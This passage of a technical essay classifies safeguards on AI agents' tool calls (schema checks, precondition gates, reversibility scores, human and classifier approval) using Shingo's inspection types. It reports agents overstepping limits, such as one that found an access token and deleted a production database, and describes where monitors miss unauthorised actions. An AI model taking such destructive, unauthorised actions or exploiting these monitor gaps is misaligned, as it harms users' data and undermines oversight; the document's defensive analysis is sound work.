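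The researchers forced a change into the gap every time, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. It shows that an early check doesn't protect against later changes. The remedy was a single database command that tests the conditions and writes only if they hold at that moment. It produced no unsafe writes under the conditions the researchers told it to test. The wire in the General Motors welder leaves similarly little room for a gap.

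### Three questions to ask of any safeguard

Three questions settle what kind of inspection a safeguard performs:

1. Does the check run before the live state changes?
2. Does it examine the conditions for the action or the action's output?
3. Does its verdict stop this action, or does it only change later ones?

The order of operations can mislead on the first question. Madden writes that each operation in a Prisma 8 migration has a "precheck", the change itself and a "postcheck". The postcheck runs after the change, but if it fails, the migration aborts without modifying the database. The change is evidently still provisional when the postcheck runs, so the postcheck examines output in a buffer and the answer to the first question is yes.

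The second question separates a call's form from the facts it depends on. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes a call that fits the tool's declared format from one that can run, for instance because the file it names exists. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives an example with both sorts of check. A user asks an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus, but two employees match the name and the user has given no reason for the bonus. One check blocks the payment because required fields are missing. Once the agent knows which Sarah to pay, another check blocks it because the user hasn't explicitly confirmed the payment. If the user meant to type $50 but confirms without looking, the $500 payment still goes through.

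It matters which condition a check examines. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records its current version, and a migration runs only if the marker matches its starting point. Madden lists a wrong connection string among the mistakes this stops, but it stops that mistake only when the two databases are at different versions. In the invented example, staging is a copy of production, so both may well be at the same version, and the migration would then run. A check of the database's identity would stop it.

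The third question concerns the response. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that estimates, before a call runs, whether anyone could undo its effects. Of its three policies for using that estimate, one refuses the call if the score is too low, one asks the user to confirm, and one only writes a log entry. All three use the same calculation, but the log-only policy lets the action go ahead, so the estimate can help only with later actions.

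The table applies the three questions to common safeguards. A schema is the declaration of which arguments a tool accepts and of what type.

| Safeguard | Before the live state changes? | What it examines | What its verdict does | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Yes | The form of the call | Stops this call | Source inspection, of form only |
| Precondition check | Yes | Facts about the world | Stops this call | Source inspection |
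| Approval by a person or model | Yes | The proposed call, and any facts the approver looks up | Stops this call | Source inspection, as far as the approver checks conditions |
| Dry run | Yes | The predicted output | Stops the real run only if someone, or the harness, acts on the report | Source inspection, if a bad report blocks the run |
| Staged work with a merge gate | Yes | Finished work in the buffer | Stops the merge | Judgment inspection of the work, source inspection of the merge |
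| Tests on the live system afterwards | No | The output | Changes later actions | Informative inspection (successive check) |
| Agent reads back its own result | No | The output | Changes later actions | Informative inspection (self-check) |
| Log review | No | The record of past actions | Changes later actions | Informative inspection |
| Undo and soft deletion | No | Nothing | Gives no verdict | Not inspection |

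Several rows depend on how people set up the safeguard. If the merge gate sends its reasons back to the agent, it also performs informative inspection. Tests become part of the merge gate if they run on the staged copy. A log counts as inspection only if someone reads it.

The agent's own reading of its result is a weak check on an error like the one in the example, because the agent would query the database through the same wrong connection, find the column gone as the engineer had asked, and report success. Shingo's worker who has misunderstood the job has the same problem. In the July incident the damage was more obvious, and the agent did notice it. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that within minutes the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage, then told the developer that the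 database was destroyed and that it was to blame. This self-check was prompt and honest, but it happened after the tables were gone.

### Limiting the effect of errors

The table includes undo because people often list it alongside checks, but it fits none of Shingo's three kinds of inspection. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* describes a broader scheme by Tsuda, whose four approaches include informative inspection, source inspection, and arranging the work so that an error is less likely, as with the part that fits on either side. Prisma 8 takes this last approach by removing the shadow database, so there is no field in which to put the wrong address. Madden concedes that an agent with the production password can still open its own connection and run any command.

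Tsuda's remaining approach is to prevent the influence of mistakes. A designer can make errors easy to reverse, as a word processor's undo command does, or separate an error from the point at which it becomes irreversible, which the chapter calls decoupling. For example, deleting an email usually just moves it to a trash folder, so the user has time to change their mind.

Railway, a company that hosts software for others, gave anyone who deleted a storage volume from its dashboard 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Its programming interface deleted volumes at once and offered no way to undo it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the company's account of an agent that used the interface in spring 2026. The agent decided that deleting something would help it fix an unrelated problem. It found an access token on its user's machine and sent Railway a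 request to delete a production volume, which held a customer's database.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* identifies the customer as PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. If the agent made the same error today, it would not destroy anything immediately.

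Such a delay is a buffer against permanent loss, but not necessarily against other harm. Deleting a volume may still take an application offline until somebody restores it. The delay also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, so the value of undo depends on how quickly informative inspection finds mistakes. If the only check is a weekly review of the agent's actions, and a wrong deletion is equally likely at any moment of the week, the review will fall within the 48 hours only two times in seven, or about 29 percent.

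Kang and colleagues sort actions into reversible ones, ones that somebody can partly make up for at a cost, such as a cancellation fee, and irreversible ones. They score a sequence of actions by its weakest step, so a single irreversible action brings the score to zero. When their system refuses a call on that basis, it performs source inspection, but it checks whether people could recover from the action, not whether the action is right. Without a backup, deleting the column from staging is as irreversible as deleting it from production, so a strict version of the rule would also block the migration the engineer wanted.

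## Is validating a tool call before it runs source inspection?

An automatic check on a tool call can examine the call's own text or facts outside the call, such as which database the connection reaches. Shingo's definition of source inspection requires a test of the conditions for good work, so checks on outside facts fit it best. Engineers build both kinds, and a call can pass one check but fail a stricter one. The mistaken migration in the invented example passes most of these checks.

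### The form of the call

The simplest validator checks a call against the tool's schema. It rejects a payment call that has no amount, or that has text where a number belongs. Most tools would reject such a call anyway.

Validating a call before it runs matters more when the tool is lenient about its input. Suppose an agent wants to test a bulk email, so it adds an argument called `test_only`, which the email tool doesn't have. If the tool ignores arguments it doesn't recognise, it sends the email to every customer. A validator that rejects undeclared arguments would block the call before any email is sent.

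A validator that only compares arguments with schemas lets calls to made-up tools through, because those tools have no schema to compare with. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, catches these calls by first looking up the tool's name in the list of registered tools. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke bad calls and counted 322 invalid ones, such as calls to nonexistent tools or calls with arguments of the wrong type.

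The models invented 3 tools in total when the provider's interface restricted them to the declared tools as they wrote, and 34 when they wrote calls as free text. Size didn't help. A model with 675 billion parameters made invalid calls on 55 percent of the free-text prompts, compared with 45 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same company. Restricting what the model can write resembles making a part symmetrical, because it removes most chances to make the error.

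Checking a tool call's form cannot catch a valid call to the wrong tool. Iyer scripted 400 calls that named one tool but carried another's arguments, and 61 passed validation because the two tools declared compatible fields.

SPARC, a validator in IBM's toolkit for building agents, goes beyond form but still works from text. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe three parts that run after the model has written a call and before the tool receives it:

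- Fixed rules reject nonexistent tools, unknown or missing arguments, and wrong types.
- One or more language models judge whether the agent chose a suitable tool, whether it invented any values, and whether a prerequisite is unmet.
- A converter changes dates, currencies and units into the format the tool expects.

If SPARC rejects a call, the harness doesn't run it, and the agent gets the reason and a suggested correction. The converter repairs the error itself, so this is Shingo's short route with no delay.

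Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customers' requests under a written company policy. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 47.0 to 48.5 percent, and the chance of succeeding at the same task in all four attempts rose from 26.0 to 30.0 percent. The larger gain on repeated attempts fits the team's view that SPARC mostly rescues near misses, where the agent would have succeeded if not for a bad call. Both gains are modest, and because they measure completed tasks, they don't show how many wrong calls SPARC stopped or how many correct ones it blocked.

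SPARC's judges look for unmet prerequisites, but they rely on the message history and the tools' descriptions. If a colleague cancelled the customer's booking a minute ago, the conversation won't show it.

### Whether the named thing exists

An existence check takes a name from the call and checks whether the thing it refers to exists. *StateMirror* gives a measure of how useful this is. It found that 9,595 of the 120,801 coding-agent calls it examined, about 8 percent, assumed something false, usually that a file or a piece of Python code existed. Its detector extracts such assumptions from a call and tests them against the live files.

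On 2,508 calls that people had labelled, 94 percent of the detector's warnings were right. The researchers also tried a deliberately crude version that flagged every assumption it extracted without looking at the files. Only 58 percent of its warnings were right, and it flagged about 90 percent of the correct calls, compared with 6 percent for the original detector.

The full detector still missed 28 percent of the bad calls. Most misses happened because it failed to extract an assumption from the call and so never tested that assumption. A check before a step covers only the conditions its designers built it to find.

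On 79 tasks, the detector cut the agent's running time by 15.8 percent, and the agent solved about as many tasks as it did without the detector.

Shell commands, the typed instructions with which an agent runs programs, allow similar checks. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a verifier that applies three tests before a command runs:

1. The shell can parse the command.
2. The program that the command names is installed.
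3. The program accepts the options in the command, according to its own help text.

Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a public collection. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by altering commands so that they were invalid. A quarter of the invalid commands had broken syntax, a quarter named a nonexistent program, and half had an invented option. The verifier caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones.

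The tests for syntax and for an installed program together caught half of the invalid commands and flagged no valid ones. This accuracy was close to guaranteed, because Althoubi used the same shell parser and program lookup to confirm that those commands were invalid. The tests caught half because the study was designed so that half of the invalid commands had one of those two faults. They are still useful, because a command that the shell can't parse is certainly wrong.

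The check on options is the uncertain part. It caught 91.6 percent of the invented options, but it also caused all 198 false alarms, each time because the verifier failed to find a real option in the program's help text. A version that let one ambiguous style of option through unchecked cut the false-positive rate to 7.0 percent and caught just as many errors. But none of the invented options was in that style, so the evaluation couldn't show how many of them this version would miss.

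False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in ordinary use than in Althoubi's test, where 80 percent of the commands were invalid. If 8 percent were invalid, as in the *StateMirror* sample, then out of 1,000 commands the verifier would catch 76 of the 79 or so bad ones and flag 92 good ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Althoubi's answer is to let the exact core block commands while the option test only warns. Because a warning doesn't stop the action, only the core then performs source inspection.

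### Silent failure

Althoubi sorts the outcomes of an attempted action into three classes:

- **Success:** the action has the intended effect.
- **Clean failure:** the harness refuses the action, or it has no effect. The agent gets a signal and can try again.
- **Silent failure:** the action takes effect in the wrong way or the wrong place, and nothing signals a problem.

In Shingo's terms, a clean failure is an error that never became a defect, and a silent failure is a defect that nobody has noticed yet. Rolling back changes whenever a tool reports an error does nothing about silent failures, because the tool reports success in those cases.

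To count them, Althoubi prepared the correct finished file for each of 640 edits to 224 Python files before running anything. Althoubi wrote each edit in several formats that coding agents use, then introduced small mismatches, such as an extra line above the target or different indentation. Similar mismatches arise when somebody changes a file after the agent has read it.

| How the edit locates its target | Correct after a mismatch | Silent failure after a mismatch |
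|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, using line numbers from before a line was added near the top, the program overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Locating an edit by function name is also risky. It changed the wrong function in 12.7 percent of cases even when nothing had moved, because some files contain two functions with the same name.

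When an edit quotes the code it changes, the program can't make the change unless it finds that text in the file, much as the General Motors welder can't run unless the wire touches a nut. A line number gives the program nothing to compare with the file.

Exact quotation is safer, but it refused more than four-fifths of the mismatched edits. Approximate matching applied nearly all of them, but when one edit changed several places, 39 percent of the results were silently wrong. Althoubi's remedy accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next candidate. It produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials but applied only 51 percent of the mismatched edits that changed a single place, compared with 98 percent for approximate matching.

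Althoubi made the faults artificially, so the 99.1 percent describes what happens to line-number edits once a file has shifted, and doesn't measure how often files shift in real agent use. The study included only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all of them valid.

Althoubi also states that the checks establish whether an action can be carried out as written, without ambiguity, but not whether the intended change is right. A valid command that deletes the wrong customer's records passes, and so does an edit that puts a logical error in the intended place. The migration command would pass too, because the shell can parse it, the program is installed and its options exist.

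### Preconditions in the current state

A tool can accept a call that the company forbids. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' actions against formal rules, points out that permission may depend on the state of the database, earlier actions, what the agent has shown the user, or whether it has already tried the operation. For example, if an agent issues the same refund twice, the second call is as well formed as the first.

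Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the effect of checking such facts on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In these tasks, the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even if the fare rules forbid it. When GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, acted as the agent, 78 percent of its failures were silent in Althoubi's sense, leaving the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

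The researchers put four small programs, called gates, between the agent and the tools. Each gate reads the database and either allows a call or blocks it and gives a reason. One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken allow it. Another checks baggage changes, a third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read.

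With the gates, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat of the test. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in a single, smaller test. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same tasks throughout, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Without the gates, the agents handled this correctly in at most 1 of 16 attempts. With them, the agents did so in all 16, because the gate checks the booking record, which the customer's story doesn't change.

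A gate can be wrong. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them correctly, and success rose slightly when the researchers removed it. Even a correct refusal doesn't complete the task. On one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

Reddy and colleagues found no benefit in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. A company that controls its own tools can therefore build the precondition into the tool, where it also applies to every other program that uses the tool.

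Engineers also have to decide what happens when a check breaks down. If one of these gates crashes, the harness lets the call through, but if the wire on the General Motors welder breaks, no current flows and the machine stays idle. Only the welder's design is compatible with a target of zero defects, but it stops good work whenever the check fails.

A single precondition can remove one kind of defect. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a rule that let an agent change records only after it had logged a successful verification. None of the agent's 467 writes came before verification, compared with 4.3 percent of writes without the rule. The rule guarantees that zero if the harness enforces it, so the completion rates are more informative. The agent completed 49.0 percent of its tasks with the rule and 46.2 percent without it, so the rule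 did not measurably reduce task completion. Another design, which moved the agent through fixed phases and limited its actions in each, completed only 20.0 percent of tasks and still let 4.4 percent of writes happen before verification.

Someone has to write these rules correctly. *Soteria* (2026), which checks agents against formal policies, reports that preparing the rules took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. Its audit of the results found some rules encoded wrongly and others left out. Like a bar-code scan, a gate can't correct a mistake in the reference it checks against. The condition must also still hold when the action takes effect, and Zheng and colleagues showed that a separate, earlier check can't guarantee this.

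### Whether anyone could undo the action

POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues that estimates whether people could undo an action, doesn't need a rule about which actions are right. Instead, a person records in advance how, if at all, somebody could reverse each kind of change. Each step in a planned sequence then receives a score between 0 and 1:

- A step that another action exactly reverses scores at or near 1.
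- A step that people can reverse only within some limit gets a similar score if the limit holds at the moment, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A step that people can partly make up for loses points for what they can't recover, such as a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible step, or one with effects outside the system, scores 0.

The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step).

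Suppose an agent plans one change that scores 0.99 and another that scores 0.855 because of a fee. The sequence gets the lower score, 0.855, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the harness allows it. Taking the minimum makes sense because one irreversible step does permanent damage even if the others are easy to reverse. But the minimum doesn't add up smaller losses, so ten cancellations, each with a fee, score the same as one.

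The researchers tested the refusing version of POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Average task reward, the benchmark's measure of completed tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. Reward for the two strongest models fell in five of six combinations, by as much as 0.24 in retail.

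In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, on the ground that they had effects outside the system. But these are often what the customer wants, and Kang and colleagues think the refusals may explain the losses in retail.

The analysis of reversibility may contribute little to the gains. In a separate test on airline tasks, the researchers removed every kind of reversal except the exact one. No airline action has an exact reversal on record, so the gate refused nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Refusing almost everything can raise the score if the right response to many requests is to leave the booking alone, which is plausible when customers ask for things the policy forbids.

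Reward also doesn't measure harm prevented, because an agent that fails a task by doing nothing can lose as much reward as one that fails by cancelling the wrong flight. Nobody labelled POLAR's 1,745 refusals as justified or not, so its miss rate and false-positive rate are unknown.

POLAR tests whether people could recover from an action, not whether the action is right, so it is closer to Tsuda's approach of limiting the influence of mistakes. It is most useful where nobody can specify the right actions in advance.

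### Checks further upstream

For an agent, vertical source inspection means checking the instructions, tool descriptions and data from which the model composed the call.

The wording of tool descriptions can cause errors. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name. In two small models, the share of wrong tool choices rose from 19–23 percent to 48–50 percent. When the researchers removed the list of tools and still asked for a call, each model tended to produce the same names repeatedly. Errors were most common where a strong tendency to produce certain names conflicted with the list the model had.

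Five existing methods for reducing wrong calls made this worse on average, because they helped with the original names but did more harm across the altered versions. Renaming a tool therefore changes a condition the agent needs to work well, and an engineer can run sample requests against the new list before the agent starts real tasks.

Many agents use tools from several outside servers, and a server may also change a tool's definition after the agent has read it. Iyer records a digital fingerprint of each definition when the agent first receives it. Before a call runs, the harness compares this fingerprint with the current definition's and rejects the call if they differ.

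The fault can also lie in the data behind the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' work, describes a system called Agent-Sentry that checks whether untrusted sources influenced a sensitive argument. A harness with such a check could refuse a payment if the account number came from an incoming email instead of the company's records.

The gate in the study by Reddy and colleagues, which makes agents read a record before changing it, also checks something earlier than the call itself, which is whether the agent had the facts it needed to compose it. The gate blocked 90 calls, 70 of them correctly. An agent can still misunderstand a record it has read. *Soteria* checks even earlier, verifying the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool.

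The step still needs its own check, even with checks upstream. In the invented migration, checking the settings file at the start of the session would miss a production address that the agent itself typed an hour later.

### When validation earns the name

Validating a tool call is source inspection if it compares the call with a fact outside the call, the action would be wrong if that fact were false, and the harness blocks the call when the comparison fails. The cancellation gate meets these conditions, and so does requiring an edit to match the code it quotes. A schema check is source inspection only in the limited sense that a tool can't do the right thing with a malformed call.

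Engineers can often turn a check of form into source inspection by changing what a call must contain. Althoubi recommends forms of action that a program can compare with the content they affect, such as quoting code. Similarly, the migration tool could require the agent to name the database it means to change, and refuse to run if that name doesn't match the live connection. This would stop an agent that meant staging but had connected to production before it dropped the column. But if the agent had misread the request and meant production, the names would match and the migration would run.

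## Is approval by a person or a second model source inspection?

Asking an agent to name the database it means to change won't help if it has misread the request. Something has to compare the call with what the user wanted, and many harnesses leave that to an approver. This is either a person who answers a prompt before the call runs or a second model that answers in the person's place. The check comes before the action, as in source inspection, but an approver usually has no condition fixed in advance to test and has to estimate whether the action fits what the user wanted.

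### The case for each reading

Approval can count as source inspection because permission is a condition for acting correctly. A refund is correct if a manager has authorised it, but if the manager withdraws that authority, the same refund is wrong, though nothing in the call has changed. An approver who notices the withdrawal before the refund is made has found a missing condition.

Any check on a call can also be described as sorting the calls that the agent has written. That description fits approval better than it fits most checks, because the approver has no fixed test to apply. The condition that makes the General Motors wire stop the welder can be stated beforehand, but nobody could list beforehand the calls that an approver will refuse after a request to "clean up my branches", and two careful people might decide differently.

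The view that approval is a form of sorting is right about the limit on its reliability. A test of a fixed condition goes wrong if the device breaks or the designer chose the wrong condition, but an approver has to estimate what somebody wanted, and that estimate can be wrong even when everything works.

Whether approval is source inspection in Shingo's full sense depends on what the approver does before answering. In the invented migration, the command is correct, so an engineer who reads only the command will probably approve it. An engineer who first looks up which database the connection reaches is performing source inspection, though the harness records the same click in both cases.

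Reading a command more carefully doesn't always help an approver. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a build command that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because of a file that the command text doesn't show. An approver needs some view of the effects, such as a preview, to tell the two cases apart.

One advantage of estimating intent over testing a fixed condition is that it can catch what Norman calls mistakes, where the agent carries out its intention correctly but the intention is wrong.

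### How auto mode decides on a tool call

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers both kinds of approver. In manual mode, a person approves most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode.

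Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describe what happens when the agent proposes a call:

1. Claude Code applies any fixed rules that the user or the company has written. A "deny" rule blocks the call, and nothing later in the sequence can overrule it. An "ask" rule sends the call to a person.
2. Calls that Anthropic treats as low-risk, such as reading a file, run without review.
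3. Other calls, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own comments and the results that tools returned.
4. The classifier's first stage gives a single yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs.
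5. If it does, the second stage goes over the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and either clears the call or blocks it.
6. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the run ends.

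The fixed rules in the first step test conditions set in advance, so they resemble the validators that run before a call. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes them from instructions in a project file, which he treats as preferences that nothing enforces. A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", and the classifier will apply it. But Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear if Claude Code removes the message that contained it when shortening a long conversation.

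The classifier's rules are written in ordinary language. Some block an action, such as sending private data to an outside service, whatever the user asked for, and others block an action unless the user specifically asked for it. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. To apply the second kind of rule, the classifier has to decide what the user's words cover.

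Anthropic hid much of the conversation from the classifier because an agent's explanation of why a call is safe might lead the classifier to allow it, and a tool's results might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Restoring this material also made the classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. When the engineers also left out the user's messages, the classifier missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

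The drawback is that the classifier lacks relevant facts. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. In the invented migration, the classifier would receive a request to migrate staging and an ordinary migration command. It would probably allow the call, because the production address would be in a settings file whose contents it never receives.

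Anthropic has since given the classifier some of these facts. The classifier now receives the current state of the code repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the agent publishes code, the classifier's input also includes whether the destination is public or private. Part of its review therefore checks facts about the world, which brings it closer to source inspection.

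### What the classifier missed in ordinary work

Anthropic published the first error rates in March 2026. Auto mode wrongly blocked about 40 (0.4 percent) of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The company also collected 52 real actions in which an agent, while trying to help, had gone beyond what the user authorised. Auto mode missed about nine (17 percent) of these.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample consists of actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterward, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

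The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary calls and missed 6.6 percent of overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about twenty but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because it wanted agents to work for long periods without interruption. After a wrong refusal, the agent usually has to make one more attempt.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the deletion or force-push as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned force-pushing. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier can often tell from the call itself whether an action is destructive, but it has to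 estimate whether the user agreed to it.

### When the authorisation is unclear

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April 2026 on cases where it was hard to judge what the user had consented to. Their 128 requests covered four routine chores: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The goal was always clear, but the requests varied in how specific the wording was, how many items they might cover, and how much harm an error could do. One request said only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and there were similar jobs nearby that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

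The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected items the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0 percent. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or 19.8 percent. Among the actions the classifier reviewed, the miss rate was 70.3 percent.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Neither study shows how often real requests are this unclear. Ji and colleagues' test had no human approvers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better. It used one version of one model, with a single run per request, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

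The right answers in this test followed mechanically from the ticket number, the owner and the environment in the request. A program with access to the list of jobs could have looked up each target's owner and refused to cancel anyone else's job, which would have been source inspection. Ji and colleagues think the classifier relied on general signs of risk instead of checking whether each target was authorised. That check would need information about the state of the environment, which the classifier's design mostly leaves out.

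Looking up the owner would not settle every request. If a user asks for "the stale jobs" without saying whose, no program can determine which ones to protect until somebody asks the user.

### Writing the permission down

A model that receives the rule and the relevant facts can do much better. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 50 operations, such as refunds and software deployments, each placed unchanged in four situations. The user had valid permission in two of them, and in the other two the permission was missing or had lapsed, so a reviewer that always refused would be wrong half the time. Each reviewer received the company's policy and the evidence about who had authorised what.

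Two of the eight reviewers were right on all 160 test cases. The other six made errors, and one of them, a reviewer designed to detect harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. On 1,215 further requests taken from published access-control examples, the best reviewer was right 99.1 percent of the time, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals.

At that point the model is checking a condition that somebody recorded in advance, so its approval is source inspection in the full sense. But the researchers took the correct answers for those 1,215 requests from the access-control programs, and a company whose permissions are already written as programs can use the program instead. The model is useful where the permission exists only in prose, such as an email handing over a task.

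Adding another reviewer prevented too few errors to justify the good work it blocked. When a second model checked everything the best one had approved, it removed the single wrong approval but also vetoed 171 lawful requests out of 767. Grout warned of a different problem with human checkers: each extra one feels less responsible.

A low miss rate can also hide a reviewer that isn't working. In one run, a small model that had to answer in a detailed format approved none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it correctly refused only 22. Its answers for the other 58 were unusable, so the harness blocked those operations by default. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations were completed. Like the General Motors welder with a broken wire, this reviewer prevented defects by stopping most of the work.

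When a user wants something harmful, whether an action fits the user's wishes is the wrong test. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave agents harmful requests together with ordinary written instructions for similar tasks. When they added a model that reviewed each proposed call for safety, the share of runs with an unsafe action fell by 24 to 46 percentage points across three benchmarks. But 6.9 to 44.0 percent of runs still included one, and the agents' success on harmless tasks fell by 3 to 8 points.

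### How closely people look

A person knows things that no classifier receives, such as which database the team is nervous about this week, but may not use that knowledge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment from before the company changed the default that August. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

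The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so 110 got past both. If a person as careful as these testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed level. Each tester met only one dangerous prompt, so the drop is a difference between people, not a change measured in the same person. It fits what engineers call approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five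 in six of the dangerous commands even near the start.

The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic reports no false-positive rate for either side of the comparison. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study favours an approver that recognises dangerous commands and provides little evidence about cases where the hard question is what the user wanted. That difference in cases mostly explains why the miss rate was 11 percent here and 81 percent in the test by Ji and colleagues.

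Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

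People also remove the check when it annoys them, as the factory workers did with their table saw guards. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

### Single prompts and whole plans

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe and right to approve, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

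The two rates measure different things. A person may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans would have done harm. Still, a rejection rate of 39 percent shows that people read plans and compare them with what they want. The user sees a plan once, and it describes a goal they can recognise, whereas a single prompt shows one command out of dozens, often with no sign of its purpose.

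The unit of review therefore affects which errors an approver can catch. If an engineer asked an agent to migrate the staging database and the agent planned to migrate production, the engineer would see the misunderstanding in the plan. The engineer could also spot a risky combination of steps that look harmless one at a time, like reading logs and then posting a summary of them to a chat channel. But if the plan correctly names staging and the connection points to the wrong database, the engineer can't see that error in the plan. Catching it still takes a check just before the script runs.

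Some users still approve actions one at a time in the few cases where an error would do serious harm. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode for work on live infrastructure and checking each call by hand. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, but it also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who already approves every action carefully.

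An "ask" rule on migrations would bring the engineer in at the right moment without adding dozens of other prompts. The engineer would still have to look up the connection before approving, unless the prompt showed the name of the live database next to the one named in the request.

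## What kind of inspection is a dry run?

A dry run reports what an action would change without changing it, so an approver doesn't have to work that out from the command alone. It is harder to classify than a schema check or an approval because it appears to be two kinds of inspection at once.

### A verdict on a stand-in

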